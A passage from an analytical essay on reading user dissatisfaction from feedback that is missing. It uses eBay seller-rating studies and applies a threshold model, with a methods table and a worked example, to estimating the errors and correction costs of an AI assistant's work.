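| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 78.6% |

A threshold would produce this pattern, in which buyers almost never report mild dissatisfaction but usually report severe dissatisfaction. Social pressure seems to be part of the reason. After the seller had praised them, mildly dissatisfied buyers became even less likely to post a neutral rating, while very dissatisfied buyers became more likely to complain, perhaps because the seller could no longer retaliate.

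The estimate of 20.4% depends heavily on how the model accounts for auctions in which neither person left a rating. These made up 11.8% of the auctions, compared with the 7.3% we would expect if the two people's decisions were unrelated. In the model, the excess can come from shared bad experiences or from people returning each other's ratings. If both people stayed silent because they didn't care enough to rate the sale of a cheap coin, the model would count some of their indifference as dissatisfaction.

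The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis used a simpler measure on eBay, the share of all of a seller's sales that receive positive feedback, so each buyer who leaves no feedback lowers the seller's score. For the coin auctions, the average would be 67% instead of 99%. Nosko and Tadelis tested a search ranking that gave weight to this measure and found that buyers who saw the ranking were more likely to return to the site.

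Counting all silence as bad can still rank sellers well, though it is unfair to sellers whose customers are too busy to leave ratings. Suppose one seller satisfies 90% of buyers and another 70%, and the rest are mildly dissatisfied. If buyers leave ratings at the rates in the table, the usual score would be 99.6% for the better seller and 98.4% for the other. Nosko and Tadelis's measure would be 61% and 47%, a much clearer difference. The measure would mislead if one seller's buyers left fewer ratings for reasons unrelated to their satisfaction.

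Either method needs a record of the sales that nobody rated. 360info points out that shoppers can't tell whether a product without reviews has had no buyers or many indifferent ones. An AI assistant's log has the same gap unless it records which work the user opened. Even then, the eBay model would need a second person's reaction to the same work. Colleagues could react to messages, but only the user is likely to see the receipts.

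### What each method can identify

The methods differ in whether they measure the size of small errors, the cost of stepping in, or how often people fail to notice.

| Method | Size of small errors | Cost of stepping in | Failure to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | Yes, if the reviewer estimates the loss | Only together with correction rates | Only together with correction rates for large errors |
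| Easier correction | Yes, if the effort before and after is known | Shows how much the effort matters | No |
| Reactions | Only roughly | No | A clear reaction shows that the person noticed |
| Asking | Yes | Yes, if people know why they held back | Yes, as far as people remember |
| Patterns of missing feedback | Only broad levels of dissatisfaction | No | No |

Random review and the correction log can together provide what neither gives alone. Suppose all the errors in the review were misplaced receipts, so that about 300 of the 1,000 silences hide one, and the log shows that the user corrected another 57. The correction rate is then 57 / 357, or 16%. Suppose the reviewer also finds that a misplaced receipt loses the user 2 minutes and a wrongly dated invoice 4 minutes, and that the user corrects 84% of the invoices. Under the noisy threshold rule,

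(2 − c) / s = −1

(4 − c) / s = 1

so s is 1 minute and c is 3. This is the reverse of changing the effort of a correction to find the error loss. Here, known error losses reveal the effort, along with any awkwardness or risk that a stopwatch would miss. The small sample matters less than one might expect. If the true error rate among the silent cases were anywhere from 17% to 43%, and the other figures were right, c would still be between about 2.8 and 3.1 minutes.

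The designer can also use the review to correct for inattention. If it showed that the user had corrected only half of the outdated agendas, presumably because they didn't see the other half, the designer could double the observed correction rates for receipts and invoices before solving the equations. All of this depends on the reviewer's estimates of how much the user loses from each error, so the user should check at least a few of those estimates.
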